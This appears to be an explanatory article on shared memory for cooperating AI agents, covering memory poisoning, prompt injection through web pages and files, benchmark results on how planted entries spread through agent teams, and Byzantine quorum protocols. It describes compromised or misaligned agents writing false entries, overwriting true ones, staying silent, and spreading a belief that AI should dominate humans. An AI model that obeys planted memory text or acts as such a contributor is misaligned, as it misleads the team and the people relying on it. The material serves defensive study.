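# Protecting the shared memory of cooperating AI agents from a corrupted contributor

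## What a shared agent memory is and who can corrupt it

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to work through a task in steps, calling tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. A shared agent memory is a store of entries that several agents can read and at least some of them can write. It lets a team of agents divide a long job, share findings and avoid repeating each other's mistakes. But one false entry can mislead the whole team, because an agent that reads an entry often cannot check it. Computer scientists have studied a related problem, how many faulty components a system can tolerate, since the early 1980s, but their results apply only partly to agent memories.

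### What agents store and how an entry reaches another agent

A language model by itself keeps nothing from one session to the next. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (Jayaram, Isahagian et al., 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that spends an hour discovering that a project needs a certain build flag, then has to rediscover it in the next session. A memory store keeps such discoveries outside the model. The paper sorts the contents into episodic memory (what happened in a task, including errors and outcomes), semantic memory (stable facts about a user, a project or an environment) and procedural memory (how to carry out a recurring operation). *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of 435 works, adds plans and task ledgers, which list open commitments, deadlines and half-finished operations.

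*Rethinking How to Remember* (2026) describes the usual design, which has three phases. First, a language model extracts the key facts from a stretch of conversation as short entries. Later, when a question comes up, the software retrieves the K stored entries most similar to it, where K is a fixed number. It then adds those entries to the question and gives the combined text to a model, which answers. The software commonly measures similarity using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when two texts have similar meanings. This doesn't test whether an entry is true, so a question about a supplier's audit will match both "the supplier passed its audit" and "the supplier failed its audit."

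Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a service in which a store is instead a collection of text files that appears as a directory in the agent's workspace. The agent reads and edits the files with its ordinary file tools, and a note in its instructions describes where to look. Several agents can work on one store at the same time, according to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*. Some systems share only part of what agents remember. In *MemCo* (2026), each agent has a local memory, and the global memory receives only abstract records that meet a threshold of evidence.

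Whatever the design, the entry ends up as words in another agent's prompt, next to the task itself. Useful information can drop away before that point. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, define a write as

w = (a, c, s, t, p)

where a is the writing agent, c the content, s the scope (which agents may see it), t its place in time and p its provenance, meaning where the content came from. A system that passes on only c gives the reader a claim without an author, a source or a date. Margalit and colleagues call the loss of that trail provenance collapse.

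### Why teams share memory

Shared memory improves agents' performance, but more on some tasks than others. In *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2026), agents running on 34 different models retrieved records of how other agents had solved earlier tasks. On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, the average success rate rose from 47% to 55%, and to 64% when a trained ranking step chose which record to show. On WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, it rose only from 18% to 20%. In separate measurements on single agents, sharing cut the tokens (the units of text that a model processes and users pay for) used per successful task by 11–34%.

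Those figures come from a favourable setting. Kim and colleagues admitted only records of attempts that the benchmark scored as successful. Most notes that agents write for each other have no such check. The experiments also had no malicious contributors, which Kim and colleagues list as a limitation.

### An example: six agents and a safety audit

Suppose a company asks six agents to research suppliers of a machine part and gives them a shared set of notes. Agent 1 reads certification documents, agent 2 compares prices, agent 3 checks delivery records and agent 4 looks into finances. Agent 5 writes a risk summary and agent 6 drafts the recommendation. One supplier has failed a safety audit, but agent 1, the only agent that has read the audit report, writes in the notes that the supplier passed.

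Agent 5 retrieves the entry and records in the risk summary that the supplier has no open safety concerns. Agent 6 now finds two entries that agree and recommends the supplier, although only one agent opened the report.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, built a similar test bed. Six agents share one store for six rounds. Once a claim is added, every agent can retrieve it from the next round onward. A separate reader, which sees only the store, then answers a question. It almost always repeats a false entry that no other entry contradicts.

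### Contributor, storage server and reader

Three roles are at work in the example, and they fail in different ways.

| Role | What it does | Who holds it in the example | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor | Writes entries | Agent 1; also agent 5, when it files the risk summary | A false entry, or a missing one |
| Storage server | Holds a copy of the entries and returns them on request | The machine or machines that hold the notes | An altered, outdated or lost entry, or different versions for different readers |
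| Reader | Retrieves entries and acts on them | Agents 5 and 6 | A wrong conclusion from a correct entry |

The roles are easy to confuse because one agent often holds two of them. Kim and colleagues use the terms "producer" and "consumer" and note that an agent may be both. The distributed-computing literature calls anything that reads or writes a "client" and distinguishes clients from servers. *Byzantine Quorum Systems* (Malkhi and Reiter, 1997) assumes n servers and any number of clients distinct from them, and treats faulty clients as a separate problem.

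Distinguishing these failures matters because extra storage servers help with only one of them. If agent 1 writes "failed" and a faulty server changes the word to "passed", copies on other servers can expose the change, provided that readers consult enough of them. Protocols that do this use quorums, which are overlapping sets of servers. If agent 1 itself falsely writes "passed", every server will store the false word, however many servers there are.

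Some contributors are easy to overlook. Jayaram and colleagues point out that users also write to an agent's memory, as do organisations that publish rules and policies. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a process called dreaming, which reorganises memory between sessions and combines what several agents have learned. Such a process is also a contributor, and an error in its summary could reach every agent at once.

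### How a contributor becomes corrupted

A corrupted contributor is a writer whose entries may be false for any reason, but the reason affects which remedies will work.

A contributor may be malicious because an attacker has taken it over, or misaligned because its training gave it aims that its developers did not intend. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, warns that the compromise of one agent in a company's pipeline can spread through its peers' trust in it until the whole network is compromised. In this version of the example, agent 1 knows that the supplier failed but writes the opposite.

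A contributor may instead be honest but misled by something it read. Language models take in instructions and data as the same kind of text, so an outsider can plant a command in a document that an agent may then obey, an attack called prompt injection. Unit 42, the security research group of Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated it against the memory of an agent on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service. Text on a web page manipulated the agent's summary of its session, which carried the planted instructions into long-term memory. In later sessions, the agent could silently leak the user's conversation history. The memory in this demonstration belonged to one agent, but in a shared store other agents would retrieve the same planted text. Anthropic warns in its documentation that an injected agent could write malicious content that later sessions read as trusted memory. In the supplier example, the supplier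 might have added a line to the audit file telling AI readers to record a pass.

Finally, a contributor may simply be wrong. Jayaram and colleagues observe that agent memories are interpretations of experience and should not count as ground truth. Ding and colleagues describe how a lesson from a single failed run can become a lasting, untested rule. Agent 1 might have confused this year's audit with an earlier one that the supplier did pass.

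Agent 6 sees the same sentence in all three cases. The difference shows when somebody asks agent 1 to check it. An agent that made a slip may well correct it on a second reading. An agent that rereads a doctored file will probably repeat its mistake, and a colleague who opens the file to help may make it too. A malicious agent will defend its entry, perhaps with invented details that it attributes to the report. Asking agent 1 to look again is therefore a reasonable remedy for a slip but not for the other two cases.

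### What a corrupted contributor can do

A corrupted contributor's most direct attack is to write new false entries, and it may not need many. In the ALFWorld experiment of Kim and colleagues, three producers accounted for 98.6% of the stored material, but the other 31 supplied 31.8% of what agents retrieved. Limiting how much each contributor may write would therefore do little to limit a corrupted contributor's influence.

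A corrupted agent can also overwrite entries. Anthropic's stores give an agent read and write access by default, so it could replace another agent's true entry with a false one, although the service keeps the earlier version. Even where contributors can only add entries, Margalit and colleagues treat a later write as possibly superseding or invalidating an earlier one. If agent 2 recorded the failed audit, agent 1 could file a newer "update" saying that the supplier had since passed.

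A contributor can also influence the memory more subtly, by repeating a claim. As Li and colleagues explain, an agent that restates a belief it retrieved adds agreement but no evidence. Honest agents do this by accident, as agent 5 did in the risk summary, but a malicious contributor can do it on purpose and reword the claim each time.

A contributor can also stay silent. Agent 1 could have read the report and written nothing, leaving the others to assume that there was no problem. Classical protocols for unreliable components often assume that a missing message will be noticed, since each component knows when to expect one. Research notes have no such schedule, so the other agents would not notice a missing entry about an audit they didn't know of. Rules for screening entries would not help either, because they only check entries that have been written.

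### Byzantine faults, n and f

The standard term for the worst case is a Byzantine fault, a failure in which a component may behave in any way at all, including sending false and conflicting messages to different parties. The term comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which several generals camped around an enemy city must agree on a plan. They communicate only by messenger, and some of them could be traitors who "may do anything they wish". A traitor can send "attack" to one colleague and "retreat" to another, or send nothing. Assuming Byzantine faults is much harsher than assuming crashes, in which a component only stops.

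In this literature, n is the number of components of one kind, and f is the largest number of them that the designer assumes may be corrupted. Lamport and colleagues proved that generals who exchange unsigned messages can reach agreement only if n is at least 3f + 1, so tolerating one traitor requires at least four generals. The supplier team has n = 6 contributors and f = 1. If four machines hold the notes, the storage servers have their own n = 4 and their own f. A bound proved for one kind of component cannot be assumed to hold for the other until someone shows that the same reasoning applies.

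The value of f is an assumption and can be wrong. Malkhi and Reiter note that break-ins may not be independent, because servers with the same hardware and software, or under the same administrators, may be compromised together. Six agents running on one language model have a similar weakness. A planted text that fools agent 1 would probably fool several of the others if they read it, and f = 1 would then be too low.

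Malkhi and Reiter call a server or client correct if it obeys its specification. An agent that follows the storage protocol exactly but sends the same false sentence to every server is therefore a correct client in their sense, even though it is a corrupted contributor by the definition used for agent memories.

### Three questions in one

Asking how many corrupted writers a shared memory can tolerate combines three questions, and a memory can do well on one while failing another.

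Whether all readers of a shared memory see the same entry depends on the storage servers and on the protocol for reading and writing. Lamport and colleagues call the corresponding requirement condition A, that all loyal generals decide on the same plan. This requirement can fail without any attacker. In an example from Margalit and colleagues, one agent updates a shipping address and another keeps retrieving the old one.

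The closest counterpart to requiring that an entry be true is condition B, that a few traitors cannot make the loyal generals adopt a bad plan. Lamport and colleagues found this condition "hard to formalize" and did not try to define a bad plan. They suggested combining the generals' opinions by a robust method such as a majority vote. A few traitors can swing such a vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly split, and then neither choice is clearly bad. But this argument assumes that every general has observed the enemy. In the supplier team, only one agent has read the audit report, and the other five have no observations of their own to base a vote on. A single corrupted contributor can therefore put a false entry in the notes, and adding fifty more agents who have not read the report would not prevent it.

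To remove the entry and its effects, somebody has to notice the error, find the entry and then trace whatever other agents built on it. Ding and colleagues found that only 27 of the 435 works in their survey offer any mechanism for rollback, which means undoing the effects of a bad record. Anthropic's service lets developers restore an earlier version of a memory, but after they restored the audit entry, agent 5's risk summary would still list no open safety concerns.

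## What one false entry does to the agents that read it

A false entry does harm only if it gets into the memory, a later agent retrieves it and acts on it, and it survives any attempt at correction. Researchers have measured each of these stages, usually in separate experiments on simulated tasks. In most of these experiments they planted the harmful text themselves, so the percentages show how often an attack works once somebody tries it, not how often attacks happen.

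### How a false entry gets in

Memory poisoning means getting a false or harmful entry into an agent's memory so that the entry affects later work. Some early attacks assumed that the attacker could edit the memory directly. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) showed that ordinary requests can be enough. In this attack, MINJA, one user's questions lead an agent to write malicious records into its own memory, which then mislead it when it serves other users.

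Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, considered an attacker who cannot even talk to the agent, but can put text where the agent will read it, such as on a web page or in an email. They identified four "write channels" through which such text can become memory:

- Explicit instruction: the text tells the agent to remember something, and the agent does.
- Standing policy: the developer has told the agent to save relevant information, and the text looks relevant.
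- Compaction: the conversation ends or grows too long, and the agent saves a summary that includes the text.
- Experience to procedure: the agent finishes a task and saves the steps as a reusable routine, including any step that the attacker added.

Apart from explicit instruction, these channels need no command to the agent. The text only has to seem worth keeping.

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a set of 3,240 test cases, to measure how well such attacks work. In each case, an agent comes across planted text while doing a routine task, such as handling email. A language model then checks whether the agent's memory contains the planted content or a paraphrase of it. If it does, the agent gets a related request in a new session, and the researchers see whether the entry affects its response.

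The tests used two agent programs, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running on GPT-OSS-120B. Planted content reached memory in 34% of cases on OpenClaw and 67% on HERMES. Once there, it affected the later session in 17% of cases on OpenClaw and 65% on HERMES. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

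Because both programs ran on the same model, the gap probably comes from how they handle memory. HERMES saves information more freely and starts compacting at only 2,200 characters. It also loads its saved memory into every new session, whereas an OpenClaw agent sees an entry only by searching for it. Dash and colleagues conclude that agents that write and retrieve memories more readily are easier to poison. A comparison of two programs cannot show which of these differences matters most.

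The best of the four existing prompt-injection detectors tested caught 84% of the attacks that contained visible warning signs, such as explicit commands, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary information. "The supplier passed its audit" belongs to the second group because nothing in its wording is suspicious.

### From a stored entry to a harmful action

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed planted text for longer. The benchmark has 155 series of tasks in office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. The researchers add harmful text to a single tool result, then let the agent continue with its remaining tasks. Any effect in a later session has to come through memory, because each session starts with an empty conversation.

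The table gives results for the 93 series that stay within one kind of work. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. For the last column, another model had repeatedly revised the planted text to suit each memory system.

| Memory system | Runs in which the system stored the text | Later sessions that retrieved it | Runs in which the agent later acted on it | The same, with revised text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
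| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 46% | 71% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 39% | 67% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 25% | 30% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 17% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 15% | 40% |

Four of the five systems almost always stored the planted text, so most of the difference arose after storage. In one Graphiti run that the researchers inspected, the system had stored the text word for word, but its search returned short facts that left it out. Agents acted on the original planted text in at most about a quarter of the sessions that retrieved it.

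With A-MEM, Graphiti and Mem0, the revised text was less likely than the original to change the agent's behaviour in the session where it arrived. With Graphiti, it changed behaviour in that session in only 4% of runs, compared with 23% for the original, but it affected more runs in later sessions. A monitor that checked only the first session would have missed most of the attacks on Graphiti.

A well-filled memory gave some protection. When Yang and colleagues loaded about 50 earlier conversations before planting the text, agents retrieved it less often because more entries competed with it. Agents using Letta never acted on the planted text, while those using Memora still did so in 45% of runs, though in only 5% of individual tasks.

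Yang and colleagues also checked whether agents were retrieving the original entry or copies of it. An agent that acts on a planted instruction may record what it did, and that record can contain the instruction. In 18–40% of the sessions that retrieved planted content, at least some of it came from such copies, and the range rose to 37–63% with the revised text. The researchers suggest that several matching entries can make an instruction look like an established requirement.

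### How it spreads through a team

MPBench and MemoryDojo test one agent at a time, and Dash and colleagues explicitly exclude memories that several users share. In a team, other agents retrieve a false entry for their own tasks. Ding and colleagues cite evidence that poisoned content spreads more easily when agents share a memory than when each has its own.

Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues (2026), in *HARP*, measured this kind of spread in a simulated finance team of seven agents, all running on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. They ran each request with and without tampering, and scored how far each agent's output changed in its numbers, wording, names and decisions. They then calculated

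harm amplification = H_global / H_local

where H_local is the total change in the outputs of the agents under attack, and H_global is the total change across all participating agents. A value of 1 means that the harm stayed where it started.

| Type of attack | Success rate | Harm amplification | Impact of the attack (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One corrupted agent | 58% | 3.91 | 0.18 |
| Several corrupted agents working together | 69% | 1.47 | 0.30 |
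| Corrupted shared context, such as shared memory | 71% | 1.64 | 0.33 |
| Delayed attack, or one that persists in memory | 60% | 1.49 | 0.49 |

When one agent was corrupted, about three-quarters of the total change appeared in the outputs of agents that nobody had tampered with. The most damaging corrupted agent understated risk, and it succeeded in 88% of attempts because later agents treated its rating as evidence. An agent that misreports a safety audit has a similar position in the supplier team. But some of the change in the other agents' outputs may be ordinary variation, since two clean runs of a language model would also differ in wording.

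Attacks that corrupted the shared context had the highest success rate, even though the agents stayed honest. The agents agreed on the wrong answer because they had read the same false information.

Restricting the memory to successful work does not necessarily keep false statements out. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) considers a team whose shared memory holds full records of tasks verified as successful. The verification covers only the team's final answer, so a malicious member can plant a false statement elsewhere in the record. An attacker can later cite that statement to justify a wrong answer.

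An entry can also pass on a bad habit without stating anything false. *Memory Contagion* (2026) gives the example of an evaluator that prefers long answers. Once the memory fills with long answers, later agents imitate them, even if their own evaluator has no such preference. The effect appeared when as few as 20% of memories were biased, though it does not occur in every agent system.

#### Ideas that ask to be passed on

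*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies beliefs and instructions that lead agents to spread them. In one experiment, six agents worked on a shared coding project, and the researchers gave one of them a belief to promote. That agent could only send messages. The researchers counted another agent as converted if its memory file clearly advocated the belief at the end.

The harmful belief that AI systems should dominate humans spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless beliefs, such as a devotion to whales, generally spread more easily. Few agents adopted the belief when the first agent could reach only one other agent, which would have to persuade the rest.

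Another experiment tested longer chains. After two agents exchanged messages, the software erased their conversation and kept only their files. Any newly converted agent then met another agent. If each meeting converts the other agent with probability p, an idea tends to spread exponentially when each converted agent meets more than 1/p others.

Agents passed on harmful or unwanted instructions in 55% of meetings when they had stored them in a file that the software loaded at the start of every session. When the instructions were in another file, the rate was only 17%, mostly because the agent never brought them up. Automatic loading also went with greater harm in the comparison of HERMES and OpenClaw.

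Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune to them. But a false audit result contains no request to copy it, so such a warning would probably do little against it.

#### False facts that a group repeats

*When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (Xu, An and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of plain factual errors. An agent first answered a multiple-choice question alone. It then read messages from a scripted group whose members all argued for the same wrong answer, and answered again. The study covered 13 models and 4,838 questions.

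Every model abandoned some of its initially correct answers, from 15% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 69% for Qwen3-32B. For GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a group of one changed about 37% of correct answers, and a group of seven changed about 56%. The groups contained no honest dissenters, so the experiment does not show how often one liar would change a model's answer if other agents contradicted the liar.

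The researchers then had the agent summarise the discussion and answer later from the summary alone, much as an agent would from its memory. The share of correct answers that GPT-5 abandoned fell from 27% to 3%. Claude 3.5 Haiku barely improved, from 53% to 49%, and Llama 3.1 8B got worse, from 62% to 85%. Xu and colleagues report an even lower figure for GPT-5, 1.67%, after a discussion in which the group members played assigned roles. But they also report a 39% error rate for GPT-5 in that condition, which is incompatible with the 1.67% figure by their own definitions.

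Training agents to distrust each other can make them abandon correct answers. After training only to resist false claims, Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 38.5% of its correct answers in discussions where the rest of the group was right. Adding examples of good advice to the training reduced this to 1.1%, and the model still resisted most false claims.

### Why marking an entry as wrong may not stop it

David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, told O'Flaherty (2026), in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, that an assistant may act on a planted fact weeks after the conversation that introduced it, in another conversation the attacker has nothing to do with. The obvious response is to correct the entry once somebody notices it.

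Many memory systems mark a corrected entry as invalid and keep it for the record instead of deleting it. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) calls this soft revocation and tests whether the mark has any effect on agents. The study involved no attacker. The invalid entries were an organisation's own old policies, such as a rule that one reviewer is enough to approve a software release, and each had a stricter replacement in the same store.

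In Graphiti, agents acted on the revoked policy in 358 of 810 runs, or 44.2%. The store returned both policies and ranked the revoked one first in every scenario. Because the agents received only the text of the entries, they couldn't see which policy was invalid. Mem0 hides expired entries by default, and no agent took the unsafe action with that setting. With it turned off, the rate rose to 42.1%. Zep tracks revocations but does not pass that information to the application, so the application cannot filter by it.

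The averages combine scenarios with very different results. Across both systems, agents took the unsafe action in 81% of runs when their instructions contained no relevant safety rule, and in 13% when the instructions forbade it.

Telling agents to disregard outdated facts only reduced the overall rate from 43% to 37%, because they still had to guess which facts were outdated. A filter that removed revoked entries before agents could read them reduced it to zero in 1,620 runs, but no agent wrote to the store in those runs.

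#### How a decision becomes a new entry

The supplier example, which is not from the study, shows what can happen when agents do write back:

1. Someone discovers that the supplier failed its audit. The memory system marks the "passed" entry as invalid, keeps it, and adds a correct entry.
2. Agent 6 looks up the audit. The store returns both entries without showing which is invalid, and agent 6 follows the old one.
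3. Agent 6 records a new entry: "We approved this supplier." The store treats it as current, because nobody has revoked it.
4. A developer turns on the filter, which hides the old "passed" entry from all agents.
5. Another agent has to place an order. It finds the approval, orders the parts and records the order, which makes the supplier look even more trustworthy to the next agent.

The filter works as designed throughout, but the error has moved into entries that the filter has no reason to remove.

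Shen and colleagues tested this loop on Graphiti, using the runs in which the first agent had made the unsafe choice. When they stored its decision directly as a new entry, agents with related tasks chose the unsafe action 72%, 79% and 83% of the time at three successive steps, despite the filter.

The effect was much smaller when the decision went through Graphiti's normal process for adding information. Graphiti stored only 43 of 358 decisions and marked 21 of those as superseded, and the unsafe rates at the three steps were between 7% and 13%. When the decision remained as a current entry, however, the next agent made the unsafe choice in 19 of 22 runs, compared with 8 of the other 336. The danger therefore depends heavily on whether a system keeps its agents' decisions. A team that deliberately keeps a decision log should expect rates closer to the higher figures.

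Adding a reviewer that read the same memory offered little protection. In another test, an agent carried out a task and a reviewer independently looked up which action the policy required. When the first agent chose wrongly, the reviewer made the same choice in 96% of runs. Even when the first agent recorded nothing, the reviewer repeated the error in 82% of runs, because it retrieved the same revoked policy. Filtering every agent's reads removed the problem, but only in a test where the store contained no earlier bad decisions.

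Li and colleagues found a limit to the damage from such loops. When they stopped agents from rereading the shared memory, the number of false entries hardly changed, so rereading had mostly increased agreement with errors that came from outside.

### Evidence from systems in use

Reports of poisoned memories outside experiments are scarce. Dash and colleagues mention incidents involving Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock, but the Bedrock case was a demonstration by security researchers. Papadopoulos and colleagues examined activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several attempts to start self-spreading messages but no evidence that any had spread very successfully. Their own attempts on a local copy of the network mostly failed. Agents were more suspicious of public posts than of direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the planted ones.

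The experiments could overstate the danger, because researchers chose or refined many of the attacks to work against particular systems. They could also understate it, since Rahman and colleagues, for example, did not test attackers who adapt to defences. We cannot judge the danger from the lack of reports, because many memory systems keep no reliable record of where an entry came from. A company that bought from the wrong supplier might never trace the decision back to a false entry in its agents' memory.

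## How many corrupted storage servers a replicated memory can survive

Memory poisoning usually works through an agent, but a faulty storage server can also alter an entry or keep returning an outdated one. The usual defence is replication, which means keeping copies on several servers and comparing them.

A reader cannot wait for every server to reply, because a single silent one would then block the whole memory. Malkhi and Reiter found that, to tolerate up to f servers with Byzantine faults, a memory needs 3f + 1 servers if writers sign their entries, 4f + 1 if they don't, and 5f if readers also do not know which failures the designer assumed.

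### Writing to one quorum and reading from another

Malkhi and Reiter describe a protocol for a single stored value, which can stand for one entry in the notes. Each server keeps a copy of the value with a timestamp, which works as a version number. A write has three steps:

1. The writer asks servers for their timestamps until every server in some quorum has answered.
2. It chooses a timestamp higher than all of these and higher than any it has used before.
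3. It sends the value and the new timestamp to servers until every server in some quorum has acknowledged them.

A server replaces its copy only if the new timestamp is higher than the one it holds, but it sends an acknowledgement either way. Two writers never choose the same timestamp, because each can add its own name to the end of the number.

To read the entry, an agent collects copies from every server in a quorum and applies a rule to choose among them. This quorum may differ from the writer's, but any two quorums overlap, so at least one server the reader consults has received the latest completed write.

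Quorums also have to be small enough that a reader can always get replies from a full one. The protocol assumes no limit on message delay, so a reader cannot tell a faulty server that stays silent from an honest one that is slow. It can count on only n − f replies, and it could wait forever for a larger quorum.

This protects an entry that the reader asks for by name. A similarity search is harder to protect because a faulty server can omit matching entries from its results.

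### Why an overlap of one server is not enough

If servers can crash but never return false data, any two quorums need to share only one server. Suppose three servers, A, B and C, hold the entry "audit pending" with timestamp 7, and any two of them form a quorum. Agent 1 writes "failed" with timestamp 8 to A and B. Agent 6 then reads from B and C, sees timestamps 8 and 7, and correctly chooses "failed".

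Now suppose B is faulty. It can acknowledge the write but keep returning "audit pending", so agent 6 never learns of the result. It can also return "passed" with timestamp 9, which looks like the newest version. Malkhi, Reiter and Wool (1997), in *The Load and Availability of Byzantine Quorum Systems*, identify the general problem that two quorums may overlap only in faulty servers.

If agent 1 digitally signs its entries, B cannot forge a "passed" entry in agent 1's name, but it can still return the old entry, whose signature is valid. So signed entries still need a larger overlap.

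### Deriving the three thresholds

All three thresholds follow from one count. Take the largest quorums that a reader can rely on, which have n − f servers. Each quorum leaves out f servers, so two quorums share at least n − 2f. Up to f of the shared servers may be faulty. In the worst case, the replies to a reader therefore consist of

- n − 3f copies of the latest value, from honest servers
- f out-of-date copies, from honest servers that the writer's quorum left out
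- f replies with any content at all, from faulty servers.

With signed entries, the reader discards every reply with an invalid signature and takes the remaining one with the highest timestamp. One honest, up-to-date copy is enough, so the requirement is n − 3f ≥ 1, or n ≥ 3f + 1. Malkhi and Reiter call this a dissemination quorum system. The signature has to cover the timestamp as well as the text, or a faulty server could attach a higher timestamp to an old entry.

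Without signatures, the reader can use a masking quorum system to rule out made-up values. The reader accepts a value only if at least f + 1 servers return it with the same timestamp, since f faulty servers cannot produce that many matching replies alone. It then takes the newest accepted value. The n − 3f honest, up-to-date copies must meet this threshold by themselves, so n − 3f ≥ f + 1, or n ≥ 4f + 1.

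To apply that rule, a reader must know f. Malkhi and Reiter give two reasons for withholding it. Knowing f can complicate the reader's task, especially when the assumption about failures is more detailed than a single number, and revealing it shows an attacker which failures would defeat the system. The only alternative they knew of was a vote, in which the reader takes the pair of value and timestamp that occurs most often. Faulty servers can then vote with honest servers that are out of date, giving an old value up to 2f votes. The latest value must get at least as many, so n − 3f ≥ 2f, or n ≥ 5f. Quorum systems of this kind are called opaque.

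A memory with more servers than the minimum can use quorums smaller than n − f. The table gives the smallest quorum size that preserves the necessary overlap (⌈ ⌉ means rounding up) and what that size is when n is at its minimum.

| Quorum system | Minimum n | Quorum size | f = 1 | f = 2 | f = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissemination (signed entries) | 3f + 1 | ⌈(n + f + 1)/2⌉ | 3 of 4 | 5 of 7 | 7 of 10 |
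| Masking (unsigned entries) | 4f + 1 | ⌈(n + 2f + 1)/2⌉ | 4 of 5 | 7 of 9 | 10 of 13 |
| Opaque (unsigned entries, reader does not know f) | 5f | ⌈(2n + 2f)/3⌉ | 4 of 5 | 8 of 10 | 12 of 15 |

### The same audit entry with one faulty server

Suppose that the servers start with "audit pending" at timestamp 7, agent 1 writes "failed" at timestamp 8, and server B is faulty.

With signed entries, four servers are enough. Agent 1 writes to A, B and C, and agent 6 reads from B, C and D. The two quorums share B and C, but B is corrupted. C returns "failed" with a valid signature, D returns the old entry, and at worst B returns the old entry too. Agent 6 chooses "failed" because it has the highest valid timestamp.

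Without signatures on the entries, the same four servers would not be enough. C would return "failed" at 8, D would return "pending" at 7, and B could return "passed" at 9. *Byzantine Disk Paxos* (Abraham, Chockler and colleagues, 2004) explains that a reader cannot distinguish a value that one honest server returns from one that a corrupt server made up.

A fifth server, E, solves this. Agent 1 writes to A, B, C and D, and agent 6 reads from B, C, D and E. The overlap is now B, C and D, of which C and D are honest. Both return "failed" at 8, so this value comes from the required two servers. Only B returns "passed" at 9, so agent 6 discards it.

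The opaque system has the same five servers and the same quorums, but agent 6 now takes a vote. If B invents a "passed" entry, that entry loses by two votes to one. If B instead copies E's reply, "pending" at timestamp 7 and "failed" at timestamp 8 get two votes each. Agent 6 breaks the tie by taking the higher timestamp, so it again chooses "failed". B cannot avoid this by raising the timestamp on "pending", because its reply would then no longer match E's and there would be no tie.

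These guarantees apply to a read that does not overlap with a write. If agent 6 reads while agent 1 is writing, a masking system may return no value, and agent 6 has to try again. A dissemination system returns the previous value or one that an agent is currently writing.

### Protocols that need fewer servers

The bound of 4f + 1 applies to masking quorum systems, but other protocols can store unsigned entries on fewer servers by sending more messages. A protocol by Abraham and colleagues needs only 3f + 1 servers for an entry that a single agent writes. The writer sends each value in two rounds, and a reader may need up to f + 1 rounds to confirm it.

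The protocol in Martin, Alvisi and Dahlin's *Minimal Byzantine Storage* also needs only 3f + 1 servers, and it allows several writers. Servers keep forwarding new updates to a reader until its read finishes, so the reader can follow a write in progress instead of relying on one reply from each server. The paper also proves that any protocol in which the writer can determine when its write is complete needs at least 3f + 1 servers, whether or not entries are signed.

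Giving up confirmation that a write is complete saves another f servers. *Small Byzantine Quorum Systems*, by Martin, Alvisi and Dahlin, describes a protocol in which the writer sends its entry without waiting for acknowledgements and relies on the network to deliver every message eventually. With signed entries, 13 servers can then tolerate six faulty ones instead of four. But agent 1 could record the failed audit without knowing when agent 6 would be able to see it. If agent 6 were about to place an order, it might be better to tolerate only four faulty servers and have confirmed writes.

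### How much work the busiest server does

Replication adds work, because every operation involves several servers. Malkhi and Reiter measure this by load, which is the share of operations that reach the busiest server. They define it for the best case, in which no server fails and agents spread their requests over the quorums as evenly as the system allows. Formally, a strategy w gives each quorum Q a probability w(Q), and these probabilities add up to 1. Then

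load = min over w of [ max over servers u of ( sum of w(Q) over all quorums Q that contain u ) ]

If any q of the n servers form a quorum, the load is q/n. With the minimum number of servers needed to tolerate one faulty server, the load is 75% for signed entries and 80% for unsigned ones. Adding servers can lower the load, but it stays above 50% because quorums of this kind always contain more than half of the servers.

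A grid can reduce the load further. Malkhi and Reiter arrange the servers in a square with √n rows and √n columns, and define a quorum as one full column plus 2f + 1 full rows. The column of one quorum crosses all the chosen rows of any other, so any two quorums share at least the 2f + 1 servers that a masking system requires. Since f faulty servers can make up to f rows unusable, the square needs at least 3f + 1 rows, which means at least 16 servers to tolerate one faulty server.

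The benefit appears only in large systems. The table compares the two methods for f = 1 and shows the lowest load any masking system could have.

| Servers | Load if any q servers form a quorum | Load of the grid | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 63% | 81% | 43% |
| 49 | 53% | 51% | 25% |
| 100 | 52% | 37% | 17% |
| 1,024 | 50% | 12% | 5% |

The lower bound on the load is √((2f + 1)/n), which Malkhi and colleagues prove using the size c of the smallest quorum. Every operation uses a quorum that shares at least 2f + 1 servers with this smallest one, so some server among those c handles at least (2f + 1)/c of all operations. Every operation also uses at least c of the n servers, so some server handles at least c/n. Making c larger lowers the first figure but raises the second. They are equal when c = √((2f + 1)n), where both equal the bound.

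Malkhi and colleagues come close to the bound with a grid in which a quorum consists of √(f + 1) rows and √(f + 1) columns. With 1,024 servers, this grid tolerates 15 faulty ones at a load of about 23%, while the minimum possible is 17%. The original grid with the same number of servers tolerates only ten, at a load of 67%.

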